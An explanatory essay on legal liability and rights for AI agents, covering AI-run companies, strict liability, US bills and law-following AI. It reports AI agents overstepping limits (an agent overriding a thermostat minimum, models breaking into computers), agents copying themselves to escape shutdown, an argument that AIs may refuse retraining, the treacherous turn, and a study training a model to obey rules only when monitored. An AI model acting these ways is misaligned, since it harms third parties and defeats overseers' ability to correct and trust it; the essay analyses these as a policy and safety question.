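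| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI is peaceful, humans get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by doing nothing. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

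Salib and Goldstein argue that current law helps keep the two sides in this trap, because an AI that can't own anything or enforce a contract gains little from dealing with humans peacefully. They would let such systems make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, which are basic private rights that companies already have. These rights depend on one another, since a contract to be paid is worth little to an AI if anyone may take the money afterwards.

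Suppose trade is worth 2 to each side. If both keep the peace, each now gets 5. A side that attacks a peaceful partner still gets 4, because the attack ends the trade. An AI that expects humans to keep the peace therefore does better by keeping it too, and the same is true of the humans.

Protecting AIs from cruelty, as the law protects some animals, would not have this effect. Such protection would benefit the AI but give humans nothing in return, so the AI would have little reason to trust them to respect it once doing so became inconvenient. Trade gives both sides a reason to continue, and it can proceed in many small deals, so neither side has to risk everything on the other's good faith.

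The rights also give an AI something a court can take. An AI that has a bank account and customers can lose both if it harms someone.

But trade does not guarantee peace. If either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack, because it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. Peace also depends on how much trade is worth. If its value to the AI falls from 2 to 0.5, the AI gets 3.5 from peace and 4 from attacking, so it attacks. This could happen if AI systems become better than people at nearly all work. The AI would still gain by leaving some tasks to people, but that gain may be tiny compared with what it could get by seizing the land and power stations that people use. The case for rights is therefore strongest while AI systems still need people, and it may fail when they are most dangerous.

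### Which AI should pay?

Salib and Goldstein's game treats the AI as a single player. In practice a court would face thousands of copies of several models, many of them working together. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues divide the problem of telling these AIs apart into what they call thin and thick identity.

Thin identity links each action to a human who may have to answer for it. Banks do something similar when they check who is behind an account. If a shopping agent commits fraud, the court can use thin identity to find out whose agent it was, without needing to know how many AI systems took part or what goals they had.

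Thick identity means sorting the AI systems themselves into lasting units, each with its own consistent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that made the choice. Suppose one copy of the shopping agent defrauds customers in Ohio, and a court empties the account of another copy in Texas. If each copy pursues only its own task, the court has punished the wrong copy, and the Ohio copy has no reason to stop.

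If two copies of an AI share a goal, the court has to punish both. Otherwise the punished copy can transfer its money to the other, just as a person might give all her property to a friend before anyone could seize it. So the court has to know how the copies' goals are related before it can choose a penalty.

### A company run by AI

The European Parliament suggested in February 2017 that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons," responsible for making good any damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the following year. The European Commission never proposed it, and by 2020 the Parliament itself opposed giving AI systems legal personality. The 2017 resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, so people would have paid the compensation. The scheme would have given victims somebody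 to claim from without giving the robot much reason to be more careful.

Arbel and colleagues want the AI to have that reason. They propose an "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and only actions carrying it would count as the company's. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to spend up to $200 on data.

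The law would require every A-corp to have identifiable human owners, which makes thin identity easy to establish. Anything done with the certificate can be traced to those owners, who could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

To establish thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on the AI systems to sort themselves by their goals. If the A-corp holds the money and computing power that any long-term goal requires, the managing AI has a strong reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, and to audit the rest. If a manager chooses badly, its subordinates will spend the company's resources on their own projects. Companies that keep making this mistake run out of money and close, so the survivors should each behave like a single agent with consistent goals. Anyone harmed can then sue the company. Damages would leave it with less to spend on the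 goals of the AI systems running it, so those systems would take precautions even if none of them cared about the law.

This is the most complete proposal for making sanctions work on an AI, and it doesn't require inspecting a model's goals. One weak point is the idea that competition will produce law-abiding companies. Competition favors companies that keep their money, which they can do by obeying the law or by hiding evidence that they broke it. Arbel and colleagues also describe the equilibrium reached after badly run companies have failed, and some of those companies will have hurt people before then.

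The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues disagree, but they don't expect voluntary A-corps to work. People who use AI agents would generally prefer that nobody could trace the agents to them, so a government would have to require registration.

### What happens when the money runs out?

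Most companies have limited liability, so if the company cannot pay its debts, its owners lose only what they invested. If A-corps had it too, some would have too little money from the start to pay the damages a court ordered.

Suppose an A-corp has $50,000 and can earn another $20,000 by taking a shortcut. There is a one-in-five chance that the shortcut does $1 million of harm, in which case a court takes everything the company has. Its expected gain is:

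$$0.8 \times 20{,}000 - 0.2 \times 50{,}000 = 6{,}000$$

The A-corp takes the shortcut, although the expected harm to other people is $200,000. It would refrain only if it had more than $80,000 of its own to lose. A larger award would make no difference, because the smaller one would already take everything the company has.

A legislature could require each A-corp to keep a minimum amount of money or buy insurance. It would also have to stop the owners from withdrawing the profits every month, since an A-corp that never has much money is hard to deter. But an A-corp with millions of dollars that its owners can't withdraw is a rich and rather independent AI, which is what opponents of these proposals fear.

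They also fear that developers and operators would use such a company to avoid paying. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* compares AI personhood to a firm's foreign subsidiary, which takes the blame while the parent keeps the profits. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) similarly think robot rights would resemble the rights of corporations more than those of humans, and could protect the AI industry from accountability.

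Some companies have already tried something like this without any change in the law. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) collects examples. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a Colorado law, it told the court that the output of its chatbot Grok was protected speech. When Grok praised Hitler, xAI blamed a code update, and the apology appeared under Grok's name. The essay also cites Air Canada's attempt to disown its chatbot. Stanger and Schneier call the result "agency without accountability." Their essay is mostly about speech, but the argument is stronger for break-ins and deleted databases, which no company can defend as free expression.

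Making an AI liable could let its operator escape liability, depending on how a legislature writes the rule. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be able to hold AI agents liable "either in addition to or instead of" the people behind them. If the AI's liability is always additional, a victim can sue the AI and still keep any claims against those people. If it can replace theirs, an operator could give a risky job to an A-corp with $50,000 and avoid paying the rest of the damages from a million-dollar accident.

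Argentina's government is asking its Congress to decide a version of this question. In 2026 President Javier Milei's government proposed a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, which could sign contracts and hold assets without human shareholders. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that even the most autonomous version needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The promoter's liability would protect a supplier who is owed money when the company opens, but it may not help someone the company injures three years later.

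Senator Daniel Bensusán, vice-chair of the committee examining the bill, objected in August that nobody would answer for the harm such companies did, according to La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026). That is slightly overstated, because a victim could still claim the company's own assets. But if the company has no shareholders and has spent its money, he is right that the victim may have nobody else to sue.

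### A thousand sister companies

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes the fullest case against AI personhood. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, argue that current AI systems do not qualify for the rights humans have by nature, because those rights depend on a lasting, unified consciousness. They also oppose giving AI systems the more limited legal status of a company, which they expect to lead step by step to a "rights monster" that takes power away from people.

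*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario in which thousands of "machine corporations", companies run entirely by AI, are registered in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and sets up new companies to hold them. If the sister companies share a goal, closing one of them achieves very little.

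Hoel and Aguirre also argue that a machine corporation would break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine, whereas the managers of an ordinary company must consider prison too. This difference is real, but executives seldom go to prison, and a large enough fine would also deter a machine corporation if someone could collect it. Collecting it is the harder problem, because software can run another thousand shell companies for the price of the computing power, while a human fraudster needs staff or time to run them.

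Courts can reverse transfers that a debtor makes to keep property from creditors, and they sometimes treat a group of companies as one. Arbel and colleagues also propose that governments control access to American markets and computing power, so that a company registered on a distant island could not easily do business without complying. This could work against companies that need customers and rented computers, but it wouldn't stop an AI system that had copied itself onto machines nobody was watching. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) considers an agent that spreads to other computers and household devices, where the copies keep working after someone shuts down the original. If nobody has registered the copies, there is no identifiable person to hold responsible and no central point from which to switch them off.

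A company run by an AI could also use its money to change the rules. *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) notes that such a company could spend money to influence elections, as other American companies can. The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a similar warning in *Nexus* (2024), imagining an incorporated AI that makes a fortune and spends it on lobbying for more AI rights. At least four US states prohibit AI personhood, but these bans might not apply to an ordinary company run by an AI. A draft bill to allow such companies in Delaware, where many American businesses are incorporated, has cleared a legislative subcommittee.

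Defenders of limited rights can answer that owning property doesn't have to lead to political influence. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can grant separately. A legislature could let a company run by an AI hold money and be sued, but forbid it to fund a campaign. This would be difficult in the United States, because the Supreme Court has held that corporations have a constitutional right to spend money on political speech. A state that lets an AI run an ordinary company might be unable to take this right away.

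Hoel and Aguirre would instead require every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They admit they have not worked out how to stop people from being paid to pose as that human. Criminals already pay people to pose as company directors, so the problem would arise quickly.

### Would rights protect an AI from being switched off?

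Harari and others also worry that an AI with rights could go to court to stop people from switching it off. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) attribute this objection to Yoshua Bengio, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark as well as Harari. Alexander and Simon reply that the law could recognize an AI's rights and still require an off-switch.

Alexander and Simon think the problem is already solved for an AI that runs a company. Governments create companies and can dissolve them, so the state has the equivalent of an off-switch. Their legal argument is convincing, but dissolving a company ends only the legal entity and leaves the software intact. That model could be running a sister company the same day, so the government would also need the power to stop the model itself.

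Alexander and Simon are more concerned with a future AI that the law recognizes as a natural person, like a human being. They don't think today's language models qualify, and they don't advocate building systems that would. Because such an AI might have a right to continued existence, they distinguish an off-switch, which suspends the system and stores its weights and current state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. American law already lets the state restrict a person's liberty to protect others, as in quarantine, pretrial detention and involuntary commitment to a hospital. Alexander and Simon argue that a reversible suspension, with regular safety reviews, could be justified the same way.

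They add that an AI with rights might cooperate more readily. Switching off a system without rights takes less paperwork, but that advantage is small if the system resists.

The argument answers the legal objection well, provided that people can still switch the system off. Alexander and Simon consider suspension acceptable because it allows the system to continue existing and pursuing its main projects. But an AI that expects to resume those projects later has less reason to fear suspension as a punishment. Deletion would be a more serious threat, but the rights they describe might prevent a court from ordering it.

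Some arguments for AI rights would also let an AI refuse retraining, the remedy that works best today. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems without rights have a reason to fake agreement with human values while quietly planning a takeover. It proposes giving them a right to be free from any interference they have not consented to. That right would presumably cover retraining, so after a break-in the developer would need the model's permission to correct it.

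## Is it enough to deter the people and companies behind the agent?

If pressure on companies already made agents behave well, there would be no need to give an AI its own money so that it could be penalized. Making the firms that build boilers liable is enough to make boilers safer. A developer chooses how to train its model, and an operator chooses what the agent is allowed to access and who monitors it. Both have money to lose, so liability can in principle change what an agent does even if penalties don't influence the agent itself.

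### From a court award to a safer agent

Take the heating agent that found a maintenance menu, overrode the minimum temperature and ruined a neighbor's piano. The neighbor's lawsuit changes what such agents do only if she can trace the damage to the agent and a court makes a company pay. The cost then has to reach a company that can fix the fault, that company has to find a fix worth paying for, and the fix has to work.

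Some harms, such as computer break-ins, can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic found its models' intrusions only because it went back through old records after the attack on Hugging Face. If victims discover and prove one harm in four, a company pays for a quarter of the damage it does, and its incentive to prevent harm is too weak unless courts multiply the awards. Some victims can prove everything and still lose in court, as the car rental firms probably would, because their losses were purely financial.

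The cost also has to reach the right company. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in a one-page summary of a model bill, complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that have little ability to test or fix the AI model. Developers might still bear the cost through lower prices, but only if customers can tell a risky model from a safe one. Gray Swan's published cheating rates help, but a property manager who accepts standard terms has probably never seen them.

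A developer weighs the risk of future claims against its other goals. Anthropic, for example, chose the more usable version of Mythos 5 over the one with more training in accepting failure. It might have chosen differently if it had expected to pay more for break-ins.

A fix is most likely to work when it limits the agent's permissions. An agent without access to the maintenance menu can't use it, however its developer trained it. Retraining is less certain to work, though Anthropic's experiments suggest it can change conduct a good deal. Liability should therefore work best on companies that give agents too much access, which was part of the problem at PocketOS and in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests.

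### When no precaution would have helped

Arbel and colleagues want the law to act on the agent as well, because even a careful company can't foresee or watch everything its agent does. Making such a company pay looks pointless, since it could not have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost.

But a company that can't make an agent safer can use it less. Steven Shavell, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, which economists call the activity level. A driver can reduce accidents by driving more slowly or less often. A court hearing a negligence claim considers the driver's speed, but rarely whether the trip was worth making.

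Suppose a hosting company's agent does 10,000 small clean-up jobs a year, saving the company $3 each, and 1,000 data migrations, saving it $200 each. Every job of either kind has a one-in-100,000 chance of destroying a stranger's data worth $500,000, and no known precaution lowers that chance. The expected harm is therefore $5 a job.

Under a negligence rule the company pays nothing, because it took all reasonable care. It runs all 11,000 jobs and causes $55,000 of expected harm a year. Under strict liability each job costs it an extra $5 on average. The clean-up jobs now lose $2 each, so the company stops them, but the migrations are still well worth doing. The company gives up $30,000 of savings and strangers avoid $50,000 of expected harm, although the agent is as dangerous on each job as before.

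Strict liability also rewards a company for finding precautions that no court would have thought to require. A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* points out that under a negligence rule, a company that studies its model's risks and releases the model anyway has produced evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to study them. Strict liability removes this incentive. The company must pay for the harm whether or not it studied the risks, so it is better off knowing them.

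The usual objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful work. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, observes that society loses little by deterring someone from transporting nuclear waste, whereas AI has very many beneficial uses. The objection has some force when the benefits go to other people. If each clean-up job also saved the hosting company's customers $4, the job would be worth $7 in all and should go ahead, but the company would still gain only $3 and would stop doing it. When a company charges for most of the value it creates, strict liability mainly stops the jobs that do more harm than good.

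It doesn't make the remaining 1,000 migrations safer. If the agent could have avoided a deletion by checking a file name, and no human could have seen the problem, Arbel and colleagues are right that the threat falls on the wrong party.

### A $1 billion company and a $50 billion loss

All this assumes that the company can pay. Shavell analyzed what happens when it can't in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

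Suppose a company worth $1 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion loss, perhaps by disabling hospitals and banks across a continent. The expected harm is $500 million. A safeguard costing $100 million would halve the chance, avoiding $250 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying.

The company, however, can lose only the $1 billion it has, so its expected loss from the disaster is $10 million. Halving the chance would save it only $5 million, so it won't spend $100 million to do that. It will also release the model for any profit above $10 million, which is one-fiftieth of the expected harm. As with the A-corp that had only $50,000, a larger award would not change either decision.

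The largest developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the threat of a loss this size could still deter them. It is less likely to deter smaller developers or anyone who runs a downloaded model through a shell company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes. Its findings describe harm on a scale that "no individual victim, deployer, or downstream provider can absorb or insure". Some developers could not absorb it either, even if the law made them strictly liable.

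### Paying for the disaster in advance

Courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, so Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that they charge companies for the risk earlier, in smaller cases where the company can afford the damages. When a modest harm shows that a company was also running an uninsurable risk, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk.

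In the example, the company could never pay $49 billion of the $50 billion loss. At a 1% chance, that uncollectable part has an expected value of $490 million. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 50% chance of causing a $10 million accident first. If a court would add $980 million in punitive damages to the $10 million, the company's expected liability rises by the missing $490 million, and it has just enough money to pay the award. If the $100 million safeguard also halves the chance of the small accident, it cuts the company's expected liability for that accident by nearly $250 million, so the company buys it.

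The scheme depends on small accidents being fairly common and having the same cause as the disaster. If the chance of a small accident were 10%, the punitive award would have to be $4.9 billion, which the company doesn't have. A company might also fix whatever causes the small accidents and leave the larger danger alone. Weil would therefore reserve the heaviest awards for harms whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

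American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 98 times the compensation. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

Liability for small incidents also requires someone to sue. The Hugging Face attack is the kind of contained incident Weil has in mind, but Slabe recounts that Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. That was a reasonable choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

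### Could insurers do the job?

Compulsory insurance, which Weil also favors, deals with the company's lack of money more directly. If the $1 billion company had to insure against the full $50 billion, its premium would be at least $500 million. An insurer that could see the safeguard working would charge about $250 million less, so the company would install it. The insurance has to be compulsory, because a company with only $1 billion to lose would not willingly pay $500 million to cover a 1% risk of losing it.

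Insurance against AI catastrophes would be hard to find. Car insurers can set prices using data from millions of past accidents, but nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Car accidents also happen one at a time, while a fault in a popular model could appear in every copy in the same week, and premiums would not cover so many claims at once. Owners of American nuclear reactors face a similar problem. They must buy private insurance and promise to contribute to a shared pool after an accident, and a federal statute caps their liability at the combined total, roughly $16 billion. After a $50 billion accident, victims would depend on Congress for most of their compensation.

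Insurance can also weaken incentives if the premium does not depend on what the company does. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, discusses no-fault compensation funds, which pay victims quickly without establishing who was to blame. Such a fund would have helped the car rental firms if its rules covered lost business. But if every developer paid the same levy, a careless one would not reduce its payments by improving. Haykel also considers offering companies immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. This would remove the threat of damages, so its value would depend on the quality of the audits.

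### The dispute in Washington

In late 2026, American politicians were arguing about whether to rely on lawsuits or write new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. At the end of that month, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding", as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports.

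Preferring lawsuits to regulation makes sense only if victims can win them, and under current law many can't. Under a federal framework that The Fulcrum describes, Congress would also avoid open-ended liability and would not hold developers responsible when somebody else misuses their tools. That does not directly contradict Bessent, since an agent that breaks into a company on its own is not a tool that somebody else misused. But anyone who wants liability to replace regulation should support a bill that fills the gaps in current law, as several proposals try to do.

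| Proposal | Who would be liable | Would reasonable care be a defense? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and sometimes deployers | Depends on the claim | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators, for hacking | Yes, for developers | Announced October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | No | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
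| Model state bill on catastrophic harm | Developers of the most advanced models | No | Published July 2026 for states to adopt |
| Slabe's "failure to prevent" offense | Companies that develop and deploy a system | Yes, if the company proves it | A proposal in an article, August 2026 |

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

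The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, is the oldest of these bills and went to the Judiciary Committee. It would classify AI systems as products, ending the argument about whether software is one, and let victims sue in federal court over a defective design or a missing warning (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*). A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, but it could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This sensibly puts liability on the company that can change the model. A much broader draft has nearly identical wording, according to a summary from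 the Office of Senator Blackburn.

Hawley's newer bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, deals with hacking. The press release that Targeted News Service carried on October 1 only announces the bill, while Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators had introduced it. The fullest account of its terms is in Chinese, in 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

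The bill would fill much of the gap Weil identified, because a prosecutor would no longer need to prove that a human intended the break-in. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was measuring their ability to do so. The case would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable, and the central evidence would be the staff's decision in June to let the test continue. But a developer that took reasonable precautions would pay nothing, so the bill would do little to limit how often companies run such tests.

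Murphy also said that executives might go to prison. That could help deter a company too poor to fear damages, because its directors can still be imprisoned after it goes bankrupt.

By contrast, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, by Stanciuc's account. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Of the three federal proposals, only this one would clearly give a careful developer a reason to limit how widely people use a risky agent, though it still could not make a company worth $1 billion pay $50 billion.

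At a Senate hearing on September 30, the law professor Paul Ohm argued that existing tort and consumer protection law is flexible enough to cover much of this conduct, but he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Other Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. The draft might override California's ban on blaming an agent's autonomy, depending on its final wording.

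Slabe wants a criminal offense for companies, modeled on a 2023 British law under which a large organization is guilty if it fails to prevent certain frauds committed for its benefit. The prosecution would have to prove that a company's AI system caused harm above some threshold. The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions, which puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence. The case would not depend on a victim being willing to sue. A court could also put a convicted company on probation and supervise its safety program, which comes closer than a fine to changing the agent. Like the Hawley-Murphy bill, though, the offense would leave a careful company free to run as many risky agents as it liked.

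### Agents that refuse illegal orders

All these proposals make somebody pay after an agent has done harm. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law and are loyal to their principals only within it. Developers would design such an agent to have "a strong motivation to obey the law", so it would not need to fear a sanction.

They contrast it with an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that obeys the law only when lawbreaking would not benefit its principal. A henchman can appear law-abiding, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop might expose the cargo. The fully loyal bidding agent was a henchman, since it would have read the rival's price list if the chance of discovery had been low enough. Raising the operator's fine makes a henchman more cautious, but it will still break the law whenever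 doing so benefits its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect some customers to want henchmen, so developers may have a commercial reason to supply them.

The danger is greatest in government, where officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits, so liability puts little pressure on anyone. A human official can at least refuse an unlawful order. For government uses, O'Keefe and colleagues would require proof that an agent follows the law before a government may deploy it. For other uses, they treat liability and law-following as complements and are unsure how much to require.

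Earlier writers on this idea usually imagined programmers translating statutes into code. Language models make that unnecessary because they can read statutes and court decisions and look up recent changes. O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey the basic parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and would let an agent sometimes take an action that it judged might be illegal.

### Whose law does the agent break?

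An AI agent has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it has no law to follow. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares two solutions to this problem.

The "fictive" approach is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. For an agent that guesses a password, the answer is obviously yes. This approach needs no new legal category, and it matches how people already talk. They can say that a king acted unlawfully even if nobody may prosecute him.

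Asking whether an agent's act would be illegal if a human did it is harder when no human could have done the same thing. Suppose an agent makes 500 copies of itself, each copy asks one employee of a rival firm an innocent question, and the answers together reveal a trade secret. If 500 people had agreed to do this, a court might call it a conspiracy, but it is unclear whether copies of one model agree to anything. This test also fails for rules written only for AI, such as a duty to disclose that one is not human, because no human could break them.

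O'Keefe therefore prefers the "actual" approach, which would give AI agents legal duties of their own but no rights. An agent could then commit a wrong, so even the careful property manager would be vicariously liable for the piano. That is an advantage, but a legislature could get the same result by declaring the operator liable. The stronger argument for actual duties is that courts could develop rules that fit how agents work, such as rules for when to treat several copies as one actor. For training today's agents, asking what a human may do is probably good enough.

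### Unclear law, conflicting laws and failed training

Under either approach, the agent has to work out what the law forbids, and even judges often disagree about that, as they did about Perplexity's shopping assistant. Refusing everything doubtful would turn away customers for no good reason. But if the agent may take some legal risk, that risk needs a limit, and an operator who controlled the limit could set it high enough that the agent would break the law for them. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to refuse clear violations of serious laws and ask a human about other possible violations.

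Sometimes two laws conflict. The United States penalizes some business with Cuba, and a European regulation forbids companies in the EU to comply with some of those American rules. An agent that handles orders for a company subject to both cannot obey both, and should leave the choice to a person who can get legal advice. Repressive laws are a harder problem. In Thailand, insulting the king can bring up to 15 years in prison, so an agent that obeyed every local law would refuse to help a Thai journalist with an article criticizing him. O'Keefe and colleagues rest part of their case on the legitimacy of laws passed by democracies, and that argument does not justify enforcing a dictator's censorship. Somebody then has to decide which laws an agent must obey. That is easier if the list is limited to a core, because nearly every country forbids fraud, theft and breaking into computers.

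The most serious risk is that the training does not work. Even an agent sincerely committed to obeying the hacking laws could do what Mythos 5 did if it mistook its surroundings for a simulation, because no law forbids an attack on an imaginary company. The agent would need to get both the facts and the law right, and remember both throughout a long task. With Mythos 5, a reminder lost much of its effect within a few steps. Anyone who can download a model's weights can also try to train the restraint away.

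An agent designed to follow the law will therefore still break it sometimes, and its victims will need a solvent company to sue. The prospect of those lawsuits also gives developers a reason to pay for better training.

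## Does good conduct within reach of the law predict conduct beyond it?

Lawsuits, fines and retraining all need somebody to carry them out. If an AI system gained control of so many computers, weapons or companies that people could no longer stop it, courts could not enforce judgments against it, and its operator or developer could not switch it off. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* focuses on the first point at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. Nobody can safely observe what a system does at that point, so people have to predict it from what systems do earlier.

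Agents already hold passwords, payment cards and access to live databases, and they mostly don't abuse them. According to figures Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic's first scan for break-ins by Claude covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found break-ins in six runs, or about one in 23,500. Break-ins were rare, although the scan missed one incident and many of the agents probably never had a reason to access a stranger's computer.

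Some people take this kind of record as evidence that more capable AI would also not seize power. Whether they are right depends on why agents behave well now.

### What would be left once the courts were gone?

Suppose a bank teller has worked beside an open vault for twenty years and never stolen anything. If she held back because she feared prison, her record is a poor guide to what she would do in a revolution, after the police had fled, but if she simply doesn't steal, she still wouldn't.

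AI agents have never had to fear prison, and most other legal sanctions take away nothing that today's agents are trying to keep. If punishment was never among an agent's reasons for behaving well, it loses none of those reasons when the courts collapse. In that respect it is safer than a teller who is honest out of fear. But its good conduct must then have some other source, which may also disappear when people lose control.

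If training has made an agent unwilling to break into computers, the agent may stay unwilling beyond the law's reach, when nobody can respond, provided the training carries over to a situation that nobody could rehearse. Some of today's good conduct may instead come from inability, as when an agent leaves a power grid alone because it lacks the ability to take control of it. Inability offers no protection once an agent is in a position to seize power, because by then it has acquired the ability. An agent may also behave well because it expects to be shut down or retrained if it doesn't. That expectation isn't a legal sanction, but it would disappear too, because it depends on a developer who is still in control.

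Loyalty to the operator may not restrain an agent beyond the law's reach either. The loyal agent that left a rival's price list alone did so only to spare its operator a fine, so it would read the list if no court could impose one. And if the operator is trying to seize power, a loyal agent has a reason to help.

### Two explanations and ten tests

Suppose there are only two possible explanations for an agent's restraint. Either it is disposed to behave well whether or not anyone can respond, or it behaves well because it expects bad consequences otherwise, such as retraining. Suppose also that both explanations predict good conduct 99% of the time where consequences apply, an invented figure. Observing good conduct there would then not help us tell which explanation is correct.

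Each new observation changes the odds between the two explanations by a simple rule:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the outcome under disposition}}{\text{chance of the outcome under consequences}}$$

For good conduct where consequences apply, the fraction is 0.99 divided by 0.99, which is 1, so even a million such cases don't change the odds between the two explanations. They are strong evidence against other possibilities, such as a reckless agent that misbehaves one time in five whatever the consequences, so the record is still useful for deciding whether to let an agent buy office supplies.

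Now suppose researchers put the agent in situations where it believes that no consequences apply. Disposition still predicts good conduct 99% of the time, but the other explanation now predicts it only 60% of the time. If the agent behaves well in ten such tests, the odds change by:

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.60}\right)^{10} \approx 150$$

Someone who began with even odds should now favor disposition by about 150 to 1. A bad outcome shifts the odds more than a good one does, because it is 40 times as likely under the second explanation. With nine good outcomes and one bad one, the odds in favor of disposition are only about 2.3 to 1. With eight good and two bad, they are about 29 to 1 against it.

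### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the most dangerous version of conditional good conduct the "treacherous turn." In the definition that Carlsmith quotes in *Scheming AIs* (2023), an AI cooperates while it is weak, increasingly so as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Carlsmith notes that the early cooperation need not be part of a plan. An AI might not think of seizing power until it can, in which case its earlier conduct would mislead people even though it had hidden nothing.

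The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn in simple simulated environments. A signal or a second agent stood in for the human observer, and the rewards favored a turn. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) did not produce one, although the team could easily plant the behavior by tampering with the training data. This result is mildly reassuring, but the agents were far simpler than a language model.

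*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result for Kimi K2.6, a language model from China. The researchers first gave the model traits that they thought ordinary training might produce, including a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a tendency to treat rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how monitoring works. They never showed it an example of behaving differently when unwatched.

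Then they trained it on tasks where a company rule conflicted with that goal. In one task, the model was a sales agent told to push a paid plan, even though the free plan always suited the customer. A file showed whether anyone was monitoring the session, and the instructions warned that breaking the rule could get the model taken out of service. The researchers rewarded the model for following the rule but trained it only on monitored sessions, so it would earn the same reward whether it always followed the rule or did so only when watched.

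Before this training, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored, depending on the task. Afterwards the gap was 43 to 95 points. When the model complied under monitoring, its written reasoning nearly always included strategic thinking about oversight.

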